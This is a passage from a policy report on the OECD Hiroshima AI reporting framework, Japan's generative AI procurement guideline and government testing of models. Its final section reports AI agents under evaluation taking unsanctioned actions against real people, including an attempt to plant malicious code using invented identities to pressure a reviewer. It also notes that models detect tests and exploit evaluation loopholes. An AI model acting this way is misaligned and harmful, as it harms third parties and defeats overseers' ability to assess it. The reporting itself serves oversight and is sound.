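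Twenty organisations from 10 countries piloted the OECD's draft *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The draft followed the code action by action and reprinted its wording above each group of questions. For example, the code encourages bounty schemes for people who report weaknesses, and respondents had to tick yes or no on whether they ran such an incentive scheme.

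The OECD launched the first full version, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, on 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. This version dropped the reprinted passages and the tick-lists and regrouped the actions into seven sections. Nearly all of its 39 questions were open-ended.

| Section | Questions | Code actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
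| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The number of questions understates the work, because some contain several others. The question on information security, for example, has five parts. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing it takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information.

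The OECD publishes each report under the name of the organisation that submitted it and invites yearly updates. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed, as of the launch, to take part. Twelve had reported by the end of April 2025, and the thirteenth, Amazon, reported in October.

### One question and three answers

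Under Action 1 of the code, developers should test their systems and reduce risks so that the systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 did not define "unreasonable", so the OECD asks companies in its questionnaire how they define it.

| Text | Treatment of "unreasonable risks" |
|---|---|
| Code, October 2023 | Developers should make sure that systems do not pose them |
| Pilot form, July 2024 | How does the organisation define or classify types of risk, for example unreasonable ones? |
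| Version 1, February 2025 | Almost the same question |
| Version 2.0, May 2026 | A tick-list on how the organisation classifies risks, then an open question on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable |

Three leading developers answered the 2025 question differently. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers in a single sentence to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub, and most of its other answers also refer to the hub. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's safety framework, under which it tracks several categories of risk, scores each model's capability and requires safeguards for a model that scores "High". Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company builds its list of risks from research and expert advice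 and revises it as the technology changes.

OpenAI describes the point at which extra safeguards become necessary, Google explains how it arrives at its categories, and Anthropic refers readers to a web page. That page may contain more detail than either of the other answers, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so the dated report does not preserve the company's policy as of April 2025. All three answers are acceptable because the OECD set no standard for a sufficient one.

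In its pilot questionnaire, the OECD asked how organisations identified the risks named under action 1 of the code, which include biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Version 1 had no such list, so a developer could answer every question without mentioning any of these dangers. In version 2.0 the OECD restored references to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, but only as examples beside one tick-box.

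### The first round

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the fullest description of them. It examines the 24 reports available in late November 2025. Japanese organisations had filed nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, while South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had a single report each. The Indian IT company Infosys filed the twenty-fifth in December.

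Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten. They included the largest American developers, consultancies and a South Korean school. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. About a third linked heavily to other documents, and about a third referred back to their earlier answers instead of answering each question separately.

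Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework reported in the first round. Meta, one of the 17, had still not reported by the end of November 2026, according to the OECD's list of reports. No Chinese organisation is on that list. In 2025, only organisations based in OECD countries, in members of a related AI partnership or in countries that adhere to the OECD Recommendation could take part. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments had joined the Hiroshima process's group of supporters but whose companies could not report.

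The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarised the companies' reports. Larger companies concentrated on society-wide risks, such as large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on problems in their own sectors. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish information about their models, while those that sell to other businesses often gave it to clients privately. Many organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large technology companies used technical methods to mark AI-generated content. These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves, which may differ from what they did. The OECD later analysed the first 20 reports more fully in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025).

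### Two studies of the first reports

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones, in April and May 2025. They usually spoke to the one or two people who had written the company's report, for 30 to 45 minutes per company, and kept individual answers anonymous. On 3 June they held a meeting at the University of Tokyo, which most of the interviewees attended along with officials and academics. Several of the eight organisations they did not interview were very small, so the study is more informative about large companies than small ones.

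Besides reading the 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, civil society representatives, developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the whole AI community. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail, and awareness among people outside such networks is probably lower. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

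Both teams found that the open-ended format made it easy to take part but hard to compare the results. Interviewees in the Tokyo study were unsure whether to write about particular models or the whole company, and whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI. Some suggested a page limit. Others valued the vagueness, because a loose definition of "advanced AI systems" left room for newer systems such as small language models and AI agents.

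The companies were also writing for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A supplier seeking contracts will naturally write a more technical report than a company trying to reassure the public. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation state its main audience at the top of its report.

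Bogen and colleagues' more serious complaint was that most answers were general and hard to verify, and that most organisations did not clearly separate existing measures from planned ones. Organisations described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. This was partly because of how the questions were worded. When asked whether they had privacy policies, companies tended to say yes but explain little about how they removed personal details from training data. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations because they relied on links to documents they had already published.

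At the June meeting, the Tokyo researchers showed participants scoring criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from reporting, and warned of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. A company could raise its score by adding impressive paragraphs to its report without changing anything it does. They recommended leaving audits and quality checks to separate mechanisms.

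The objection is reasonable for the first reports, since any score for free text of such different lengths would partly reward length. But the people objecting had an interest in the outcome. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses, and that without it a company with strong practices gains little by reporting them. Making risk measures comparable is also one of the framework's stated purposes. A narrower comparison, such as a list of companies that let outsiders test their models before release, would have avoided most of the problems of a single overall score.

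### Version 2.0

The OECD launched the second version in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Participants had asked for structured answers and separate guidance for different kinds of organisation. In its launch notice, the OECD (2026) emphasised easier access for small and medium-sized firms. *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the new form, has 31 numbered questions, many with sub-questions, and is not obviously shorter than the old one.

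Respondents now identify themselves as model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination, and a label on each question shows which of them should answer. The code's title refers only to organisations developing advanced AI systems, but Bogen and colleagues note that the G7's founding documents also include deployers, and some deployers had already reported in 2025. The table shows how far the OECD dealt with the complaints about version 1.

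| Complaint | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Free text is hard to compare | Tick-boxes on most subjects, usually with a text box |
| Unclear which role to answer in | Three defined roles, with questions labelled for each |
| Vague answers on who decides | A new question on who can approve a release, and on what evidence |
| Planned and existing measures look alike | Only a few prompts, such as a "not currently implemented" box for agent controls |
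| Few figures | A field for naming metrics, with no request for results |
| No outside check of the report | Unchanged |
| Unclear audience | No question about the intended reader |

The OECD's form also asks about voluntary texts other than the Hiroshima code. The question on thresholds cites the Seoul commitments. Two items, on testing in under-represented languages and on publishing statistics about how people use AI, cite commitments from the 2026 New Delhi summit. Another tick-box lets an organisation report that it uses the OECD's own due diligence guidance. The questionnaire is therefore becoming a place to report on several voluntary texts at once, which saves companies effort but makes it harder to tell which text, if any, prompted a given practice.

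Several questions concern AI agents. Respondents state whether they have ways to identify risks from agents that act on their own or use tools, and whether they assess what happens when several agents interact. Organisations that build or deploy agents also state which controls they apply, such as limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs.

### The second round and AI agents

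More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to use the new form. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which published a guide for newcomers based on the first reports, puts the number at 57. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and published them on 2 October. Only about 20 came from organisations on the published list of pledges. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and the consultancy Capgemini had all pledged but had not reported by the end of November. They may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

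Nine of the 31 reports came from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea had one each. No French organisation had reported in 2025. The increase is probably due in large part to France holding the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosting the launch. Continued growth may therefore depend on which government is promoting the framework. Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants reported again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four more first-time participants, from South Korea, the United States, Japan and France, submitted small reports in November.

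The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* analyses the answers about AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for purposes ranging from customer service to legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life.

Only eight reporting organisations described assessing the whole system, which includes the tools and data the model can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. The Australian agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list used a weakness in the booking system, which a test of the model alone would probably have missed. One organisation with fewer than ten employees examines each tool for what it "could do without human action", so the approach does not require a large safety team.

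These counts are useful because the OECD asked every organisation directly about agents, which it had not done in 2025. They could be too low, because an organisation may assess its whole system without reporting it, or too high, because another may report a practice it rarely follows. Participation was also voluntary, and organisations with nothing to report on agent safety had less reason to take part.

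### Overlap with EU rules

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters covered by EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

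Multiplying the two figures gives about 46%, so fewer than half of the questions even partly match EU requirements. The larger figure shows mainly that the two regimes cover the same subjects. The overlap still saves work, because a company can draw on its EU compliance evidence when it fills in the OECD form. A Hiroshima report is much less useful for EU compliance, because it is a voluntary public description and the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

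The overlap with EU law also makes it harder to tell what the G7 code achieved. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Where a company reports a practice that EU law requires, the law is a more likely cause than the code, and the report shows only that the practice is consistent with the code.

### Evidence for and against the framework

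The best-supported benefit is to the reporting organisations' internal work. In the Tokyo interviews, many participants valued having to bring departments together to agree on answers. Bogen and colleagues called the framework a potential "forcing function" because a deadline and a fixed set of questions make a company do work it might otherwise put off. Some companies only reorganised material they had already published, but others had to collect new information and prepare new documents. Several Japanese companies found the internal coordination difficult, which is some evidence that the exercise involved more than copying. But this evidence comes from the participants' own accounts, and neither study measured whether any company's systems became safer afterwards.

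Peer learning is plausible but less well documented. Some interviewees had read other companies' reports, and the Japanese ministry has identified common practices from the first round for newcomers to follow. Business customers could also use the reports to compare suppliers. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the software company Salesforce's view that the framework reduces fragmentation between national rules and rewards openness. Salesforce has reported in both rounds and has an interest in that conclusion.

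The lack of verification limits both benefits. The OECD does not check reports before publishing them, and organisations are solely responsible for their accuracy. The OECD recognises participants under a Hiroshima brand, but this does not endorse them or certify that they comply with the code, so customers would be mistaken to take the brand as a mark of quality. Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, when, and with what findings. This would take the OECD little effort and would show readers which statements had been checked.

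Version 2.0 has made companies' answers easier to compare, but not fully comparable. A company where two people occasionally attack its chatbot and a company with a permanent testing department can both tick "internal red teaming". Readers can now count how many organisations report a practice, but to judge its quality they still need the written answers, which vary in detail. It is also unclear who the answers are for, and one that satisfies an ordinary customer may be too thin for an engineer or a regulator.

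### From "do this" to "describe whether you do this"

It is much easier to check whether a company has completed the questionnaire than whether it follows the code. Anyone can see whether and when a company reported and which questions it answered. The answers are also the company's own statements, while the code contains no statements by individual developers. A journalist or former employee who knows that an answer is false can cite the company's dated statement.

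The questionnaire is not an operational requirement, however, because no organisation has to complete it. It also changes what counts as satisfying the code. Under action 7, developers should use watermarks or similar methods where technically feasible, so a developer that could do this and does not has failed to follow the code, yet it can answer the questionnaire completely and honestly by ticking "no". A company can also ignore the questionnaire without consequence, since the OECD has no means of asking it for an answer.

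Action 3 changed in a similar way. Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. In version 1, the OECD asked how often an organisation updated its transparency reports and how it covered new releases in them. The yearly answers describe a company's publishing habits, so a reader who wants test results for a particular model still has to look elsewhere.

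Tick-boxes can also change the content of an action, because the options suggest what counts as an answer. Action 11 encourages safeguards that respect intellectual property, including copyright. The safeguards listed in version 2.0 include preparing data in a "transformative" process and training that is a "non-consumptive use" of the material. Developers make similar arguments in American copyright disputes to show that they did not need permission. A company can therefore report its legal position as a safeguard.

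Version 2.0 also drops the words "bias" and "disinformation". In version 1 the OECD asked what organisations were doing to reduce "harmful bias" and to advance research on bias and disinformation. The new form has questions about fairness in data, "information integrity" and different outcomes across groups of users, which cover some of the same ground, but it no longer has a direct question about one of the harms the G7 had listed. The OECD may only have been simplifying the form, although "bias" had also become a contested word in American AI policy by then.

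A customer or government could give these answers more weight by requiring a report before signing a contract. Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments consider good reports in purchasing and funding decisions, and Japan has already included results of the Hiroshima process in its guideline for buying generative AI.

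## Japan's procurement guideline for generative AI

Japan chaired the G7 when the group drew up the Hiroshima code, and Japanese ministries now buy generative AI under a guideline that names the code. Two of the guideline's four standard forms, a check sheet for tenders and another for contracts, turn broad aims such as fairness and security into terms that officials can put to a bidder. Neither includes an item on whether the bidder has filed a Hiroshima report, so any influence of the code on purchasing must have been less direct.

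### From the Hiroshima code to the check sheets

That route runs through Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries first published in April 2024 and updated to version 1.2 in March 2026. The guidelines give voluntary advice to companies that develop, provide or use AI, and set out ten common principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. A separate part, for companies that work with the most advanced systems, adopts principles from the Hiroshima process, so the link from Hiroshima to the business guidelines counts as cited.

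The ten common principles draw on the seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Japanese government adopted in March 2019, two months before the OECD Recommendation and more than four years before the Hiroshima code. Education, fair competition and innovation appear in both lists.

The Digital Agency, which oversees the central government's computer systems, wrote the procurement guideline with the same two ministries (Digital Agency, *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI*, 2025). The government approved version 1 on 27 May 2025. Version 2.0 followed on 12 June 2026, after a public consultation that spring, and took effect on 1 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*, 2026). Version 1 covered only systems that generate text. Version 2.0 adds voice input and image and voice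 output. It also places AI agents under the same officials and incident reporting, but sets no detailed purchasing rules for them. Both versions exclude systems that handle state secrets or national security information.

The background section of version 2.0 of the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) lists three Hiroshima texts, including the code, and mentions discussions on AI governance at the OECD and other bodies. The agency does not include the code among the sources it then says it worked from, which are mainly a December 2025 government guideline under Japan's new AI law, the business guidelines, the government's cybersecurity standards and other countries' rules. The guideline's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), states more plainly that the drafters referred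 to the business guidelines, the outcomes of the Hiroshima process and discussions at the OECD and the G7.

The link between the code and the procurement guideline is cited and acknowledged, but the citation is only background. The link to the business guidelines is much stronger, because officials must act in line with the ten common principles and bidders must declare that they follow them. Those principles are the part of the business guidelines that was developed in Japan. The part that came from the Hiroshima process applies to companies working with advanced systems, and the forms do not refer to it.

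### A purchase from start to finish

Each ministry has to appoint a Chief AI Officer, usually its chief digital officer or that official's deputy. The officer writes the ministry's rules for staff, arranges training and keeps track of its generative AI systems. Other officials, whom the Digital Agency calls planners, run individual purchases. The guideline applies only to officials, so planners have to pass its conditions on to companies through the tender, the contract and their supervision of the work.

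The planner starts by defining the system's purpose and analysing its risks. If staff will put confidential information into a cloud service, the ministry should normally choose one listed under ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme. Staff should not normally enter confidential information into services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms, and they need permission to use such services for other work.

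The planner and the Chief AI Officer then judge how risky the project is, with the help of a high-risk assessment sheet that has three questions:

- Could a mistake in the output have serious effects, for example on people's basic rights, safety or property?
- Will the users be members of the public, outsiders with the knowledge to judge the output, or officials?
- Will someone judge whether the output is appropriate before it has any effect?

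Serious potential effects alone make a project probably high-risk. A system that answers emails without an official checking the replies is also probably high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it. In another of the agency's examples, registered users search for public services that suit them, read AI summaries and go on to the official page. This counts as low-risk because users can judge the results. The sheet is only an aid, and the officer should also consider details such as whether users can easily look up the sources.

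If the project seems high-risk, the Chief AI Officer reports its purpose, safeguards and quality controls to the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board. The Digital Agency runs this panel of experts, and Japan's AI safety institute takes part. The board evaluates the project and suggests ways to reduce the risk, but the officer makes the final decision on the risk level. The guideline has no equivalent to the American rule that an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet requirements.

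The planner next copies items from the 33-item procurement check sheet into the tender specification. Officials should normally require 20 of the items in every purchase. Seven more apply under certain conditions, such as when the public will use the system, and six optional ones can earn a bidder extra points. Beside each item, the agency gives examples of measures a company might take and, for nearly all of them, evidence the planner might request. Planners may drop or add items to suit the project. A tool that searches a ministry's own documents, for instance, may not need controls on harmful output.

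The contract check sheet is less strict, because planners only have to consider including its nine items. Six cover who owns and who may use the data that goes into the system, the output, and the know-how and other products of the work. The other three cover the supplier's duties on quality, its help with incidents, and its response if quality later falls. Under the suggested incident terms, the supplier would provide, within reason, the information needed to find the cause, which could include training data and algorithms. The agency warns that a supplier may be unable to guarantee a fixed level of accuracy when accuracy depends on the underlying model. In that case, it recommends a contract for technical help in improving the system.

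Before release, the planner tests the system against the specification and looks for inappropriate or biased output. The agency suggests using both internal and independent outside testers. After release, the official who runs the system monitors its quality and looks for misuse, for example by sampling logs. The official also repeats the checks before users get a major model update.

The Chief AI Officer sends the board an overview of the ministry's systems about once a quarter. The ministry must report serious failures, such as discriminatory output or false information that harms someone, to the board's secretariat when they happen and again once it has dealt with them. The agency set no deadline in days for either report.

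### What bidders have to show

The table pairs 11 items from the procurement check sheet with the closest Hiroshima action and business principle. The sheet does not refer to the Hiroshima actions, and the sources listed beside its example measures are Japanese guides, so every match with the G7 text is graded "resembling".

| Item | What the bidder has to show | Hiroshima action | Business principle |
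|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can declare that it understands and follows the business guidelines' common principles | None | All ten |
| 2 | It applies AI governance to developing and running the system | 5, governance policies | Accountability |
| 4 | It has people and procedures for handling incidents, including reports from users | 2 and 4, incidents | Accountability |
| 5 | It trains the staff involved in AI | 5, governance policies | Education and literacy |
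| 16 | It restricts harmful output, such as information on terrorism or crime | 1, risk reduction | Safety |
| 17 | It takes measures against false information | 1, risk reduction | Human-centredness |
| 18 | Users can tell the system's output from information a person provides (public services only) | 7, identifying AI content | Transparency |
| 20 | It restricts harmful bias and unjust discrimination in output (public services only) | 1, risk reduction | Fairness |
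| 23 | It handles personal information properly (where relevant) | 11, data protection | Privacy |
| 28 | It takes security measures throughout development | 6, security | Security |
| 33 | Others can verify how it developed and provides the system | 3, reporting on systems | Transparency |

Item 16 keeps the subject of the Hiroshima code but narrows its meaning. The code says a developer should consider whether its model lowers the barriers to chemical or biological weapons, while a bidder might respond to the check sheet by testing the system with prompts about such weapons and showing that it refuses to answer. A planner can check a refusal much more easily than a model's effect on weapons development, but a filter that blocks the answers leaves the knowledge in the model.

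The condition on item 20 is harder to defend. The item applies by default only when the general public uses the system, so it would not automatically cover software that helps officials assess benefit applications. Bias in that software could harm an applicant more than an offensive reply from a public chatbot would. Officials have to check every system for bias before and after release, but the bidder would not have to show anything under item 20 unless planners added it.

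Some of the wording responds to doubts about whether any company could comply. According to the summary in the Digital Agency's *First Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2025), a member objected at the board's first meeting to an item in version 1 under which a system's output should contain no harmful bias or unjust discrimination, which he considered impossible now and almost impossible in future. The secretariat replied that it wanted companies to reduce the risk and did not expect perfection, and it promised to review the wording. Version 2.0 requires bidders to show that they take measures such as restricting biased output. This condition is more realistic and easier to check, but a company can meet it with a system that still produces some biased answers.

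The risk sheet in version 1 had a fourth question about confidential and personal information. Another member thought it too strict to class a system as high-risk merely because it handled personal data, since most government uses would involve some. Version 2.0 omits the question and leaves the subject mainly to the check sheets and data protection law.

### What the forms add and what they leave out

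Several of the government's conditions protect it as a customer and have no real counterpart in the G7 text:

- **Changing suppliers.** Bidders have to identify the model they use, including its version, and design the system so that the ministry can move to another vendor or system. They can earn extra points if they can choose between several models or combine them, or if users can export chat histories and saved prompts.
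- **Language and culture.** A system that suits Japan's language and culture can also earn extra points.
- **Ownership.** The contract terms cover the ministry's prompts and data, the system's output, and whether the company may use any of it for other purposes, such as training.
- **Where companies handle data.** Officials have to consider that foreign law applies to servers abroad and that local authorities might censor or seize the data. They should ask the National Cyber Office for advice about such services, even free ones.

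The ability to change suppliers is the clearest example of a requirement that did not come from the Hiroshima Process. It fits the business principles on fair competition and innovation, and the innovation principle includes interoperability. The agency lists extra cost as a risk of depending on one vendor, and both extra cost and entrenched bias as risks of depending on one family of models.

The conditions on data are less strict than they may sound, because the guideline never requires a Japanese data centre or uses the word "region" (Hamamoto, 2026, *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*). It relies on the ISMAP assessment instead. The agency also suggests that bidders show which AI rules apply in the model provider's home country and whether these restrict the model's answers. American agencies may similarly ask vendors about changes made to comply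 with foreign regulation.

Other parts of the Hiroshima code have little or no place on the forms:

- **Action 3.** Bidders may have to give the ministry and its users a good deal of information, but no item requires a public transparency report.
- **Action 4.** Companies report incidents to the ministry, with no duty to share what they learn with other companies or researchers.
- **Action 8.** Nothing covers investment in safety research. An optional item on environmentally friendly systems touches one of the risks the G7 had in mind.
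- **Action 9.** No item concerns work on climate, health or education.
- **Action 10.** The agency suggests using standard interfaces, but bidders don't have to help develop international standards.

These omissions are mostly reasonable, because the two documents are for different companies. The G7 wrote for developers of the most advanced models, but a ministry often buys from a company that has built a service on somebody else's model. That company cannot answer for the developer's research budget or for some dangers under action 1, such as models that copy themselves. A buyer has little means of judging these dangers, and no item on the form mentions them.

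### How far the guideline works as a set of requirements

The procurement guideline is an internal government decision, not a statute, and it sets no penalty for ministries that ignore it. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law in any of the four areas of AI governance they mapped. The guideline's wording and its role in government tenders can still give it much of the effect of a requirement.

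The guideline reads as a set of requirements. The Digital Agency classes it as "Normative", its label for documents that officials have to follow when they build and manage government systems. Version 1 already had this label. Planners are to include the basic items in the specification unless the project gives them a reason not to, and the Digital Agency checks how ministries are handling the risks as part of its oversight of government IT projects.

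The guideline has no legal force, but it can bind a company through the tender process. A bidder that cannot meet a mandatory condition is unlikely to win, so it has good reason to prepare its evidence in advance. Once the winner signs, the conditions in its contract are legally enforceable. The guideline then meets the definition of an operational requirement for that purchase, because the specification and contract state what the company must do and the ministry can check whether it did. Before then, the duty is less definite, since each planner can decide which items fit the project.

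Schwab and colleagues could not tell from documents whether ministries and bidders behave this way in practice. They classified what each text requires, of whom and with what consequence. They acknowledge that only interviews can show whether people treat a weak-looking duty as binding, and that they had interviews for few jurisdictions. For Japan, they used expert interviews to verify their findings. The experts spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets researchers use what people say without identifying them.

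An interview with a well-placed expert could be reasonable evidence that ministries and bidders treat the guideline as binding, but much weaker evidence that all of them do. One person is unlikely to know how planners in 25 ministries use the forms, how often they drop items, or whether bidders change their products or only their paperwork. Readers also cannot tell whether an anonymous expert works for a ministry that wrote the guideline, a company that sells under it or a university. The researchers gathered their material in June and July 2026, before the purchasing rules in version 2.0 took effect, so the interviews can only reflect experience with version 1 or expectations about version 2.0.

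Hamamoto, who works for the Japanese AI company TIMEWELL, told foreign vendors in September 2026 that the guideline was the document their buyer would be "holding while they read your proposal". He also recommended the check sheets to private companies as a template. This suggests that at least one supplier takes the forms seriously, although his article also promotes his company's products. The Digital Agency described the two check sheets more mildly in its October 2025 slides, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドラインについて*, as a reference for officials drafting specifications and contracts.

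A researcher could settle much of this by collecting the tender specifications that ministries issued before and after May 2025, counting how many of the basic items appear in each, and asking losing bidders whether any item had hurt their bids.

### Use so far and the presentation to the G7

Most of the published figures cover how many ministries use generative AI, not how they buy it. According to the OECD's database, the September 2025 report to the advisory board confirmed that all 25 national ministries had begun to use it and that each had appointed a Chief AI Officer. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* reports a lower figure from a Digital Agency survey, about 90% of government agencies by the same month, perhaps because the two counts covered different bodies. The surveyed agencies reported no risk incidents.

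The absence of incidents may mean that the systems were safe, that officials used them for undemanding work, or that nobody recognised a failure as something to report. The number of active users is also uncertain. When a member raised this at the board's first meeting, the secretariat explained that the figures counted everyone with access. Another member worried about staff using AI tools without permission, which the ministries' reports would probably miss.

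Japan has nevertheless offered the guideline to other governments. SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting* (2026), from a news service for government contractors, reports that Vice-Minister for Digital Policy Tomiyasu presented it to the G7's digital ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Japanese government hoped it would "serve as a model for G7 members and other countries worldwide". The meeting took place the day after the OECD launched the new Hiroshima questionnaire in the same city, and two weeks before Japan approved version 2.0. Tomiyasu therefore presented either version 1, which covered only text, or a draft of version 2.0.

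Another government could copy most of the two check sheets with few changes, since buyers everywhere need to know which model they are getting and who owns the output. It would have to replace the parts that depend on Japanese institutions, including the ISMAP list and the declaration on the business guidelines. A G7 member could replace that declaration with one on the Hiroshima code, which Japan has not done.

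## The Bletchley Declaration and government testing of models

Ministries that buy AI, like Japan's, have little ability to judge what a model could do without its safeguards. A few specialist government bodies test for that. Britain and the United States set up the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model or to act on the findings.

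### What the Declaration left open

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments set out an agenda of shared evidence, risk-based national policies and better safety testing. But they left nearly every practical question about testing unanswered, including which models to test, how long before release, who should run the tests and what results would justify delaying a launch. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently.

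The idea that companies would give governments access to their models came from a separate document. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, and several leading developers backed a chair's statement that gave governments a part in testing models before and after release. British MPs treated this as a firm promise. In May 2024 a Commons committee described the outcome as "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the British institute, according to Wired-Gov. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute had by then failed to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs wanted the government to name the companies that refused. But the statement set no deadline and listed no models, so a company could decline to take part without clearly breaking it.

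### Voluntary access

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute a week before the summit, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American one on the summit's first day, so the Declaration cannot have caused either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the British institute and the summit as two parts of one response to ChatGPT, which had raised doubts about Britain's policy of regulating only the uses of AI. The government still chose not to regulate the development of frontier models.

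Both institutes obtained models through voluntary arrangements. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. A British minister said the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

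The White House added its own scheme in 2026, with an executive order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the resulting framework as a voluntary test of hacking ability. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Until it is published, outsiders cannot check what companies are supposed to do or whether they do it.

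### What a test involves

Testers look for dangerous abilities in a model and weaknesses in its safeguards. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

*Incident Report*, from the British institute now called the AI Security Institute, describes how the institute runs a cyber test. Staff build a simulated network and give an AI agent a goal, such as finding protected data. The agent then works alone over many steps. The institute can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because developers treat it as a trusted partner. It does this to measure the most a model can do, so the results do not directly predict how the public version will behave.

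In July 2026 one of these tests went wrong. The institute had run a challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the agents connected to the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

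Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but this rate does not reliably predict how often it would do so elsewhere. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents with correct instructions also went beyond their task. The institute could not determine whether the agents thought they were acting in a simulation.

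The agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it will require staff to justify internet access. It also plans a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

A model can behave better during testing because it has recognised the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release.

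### What happens to the results

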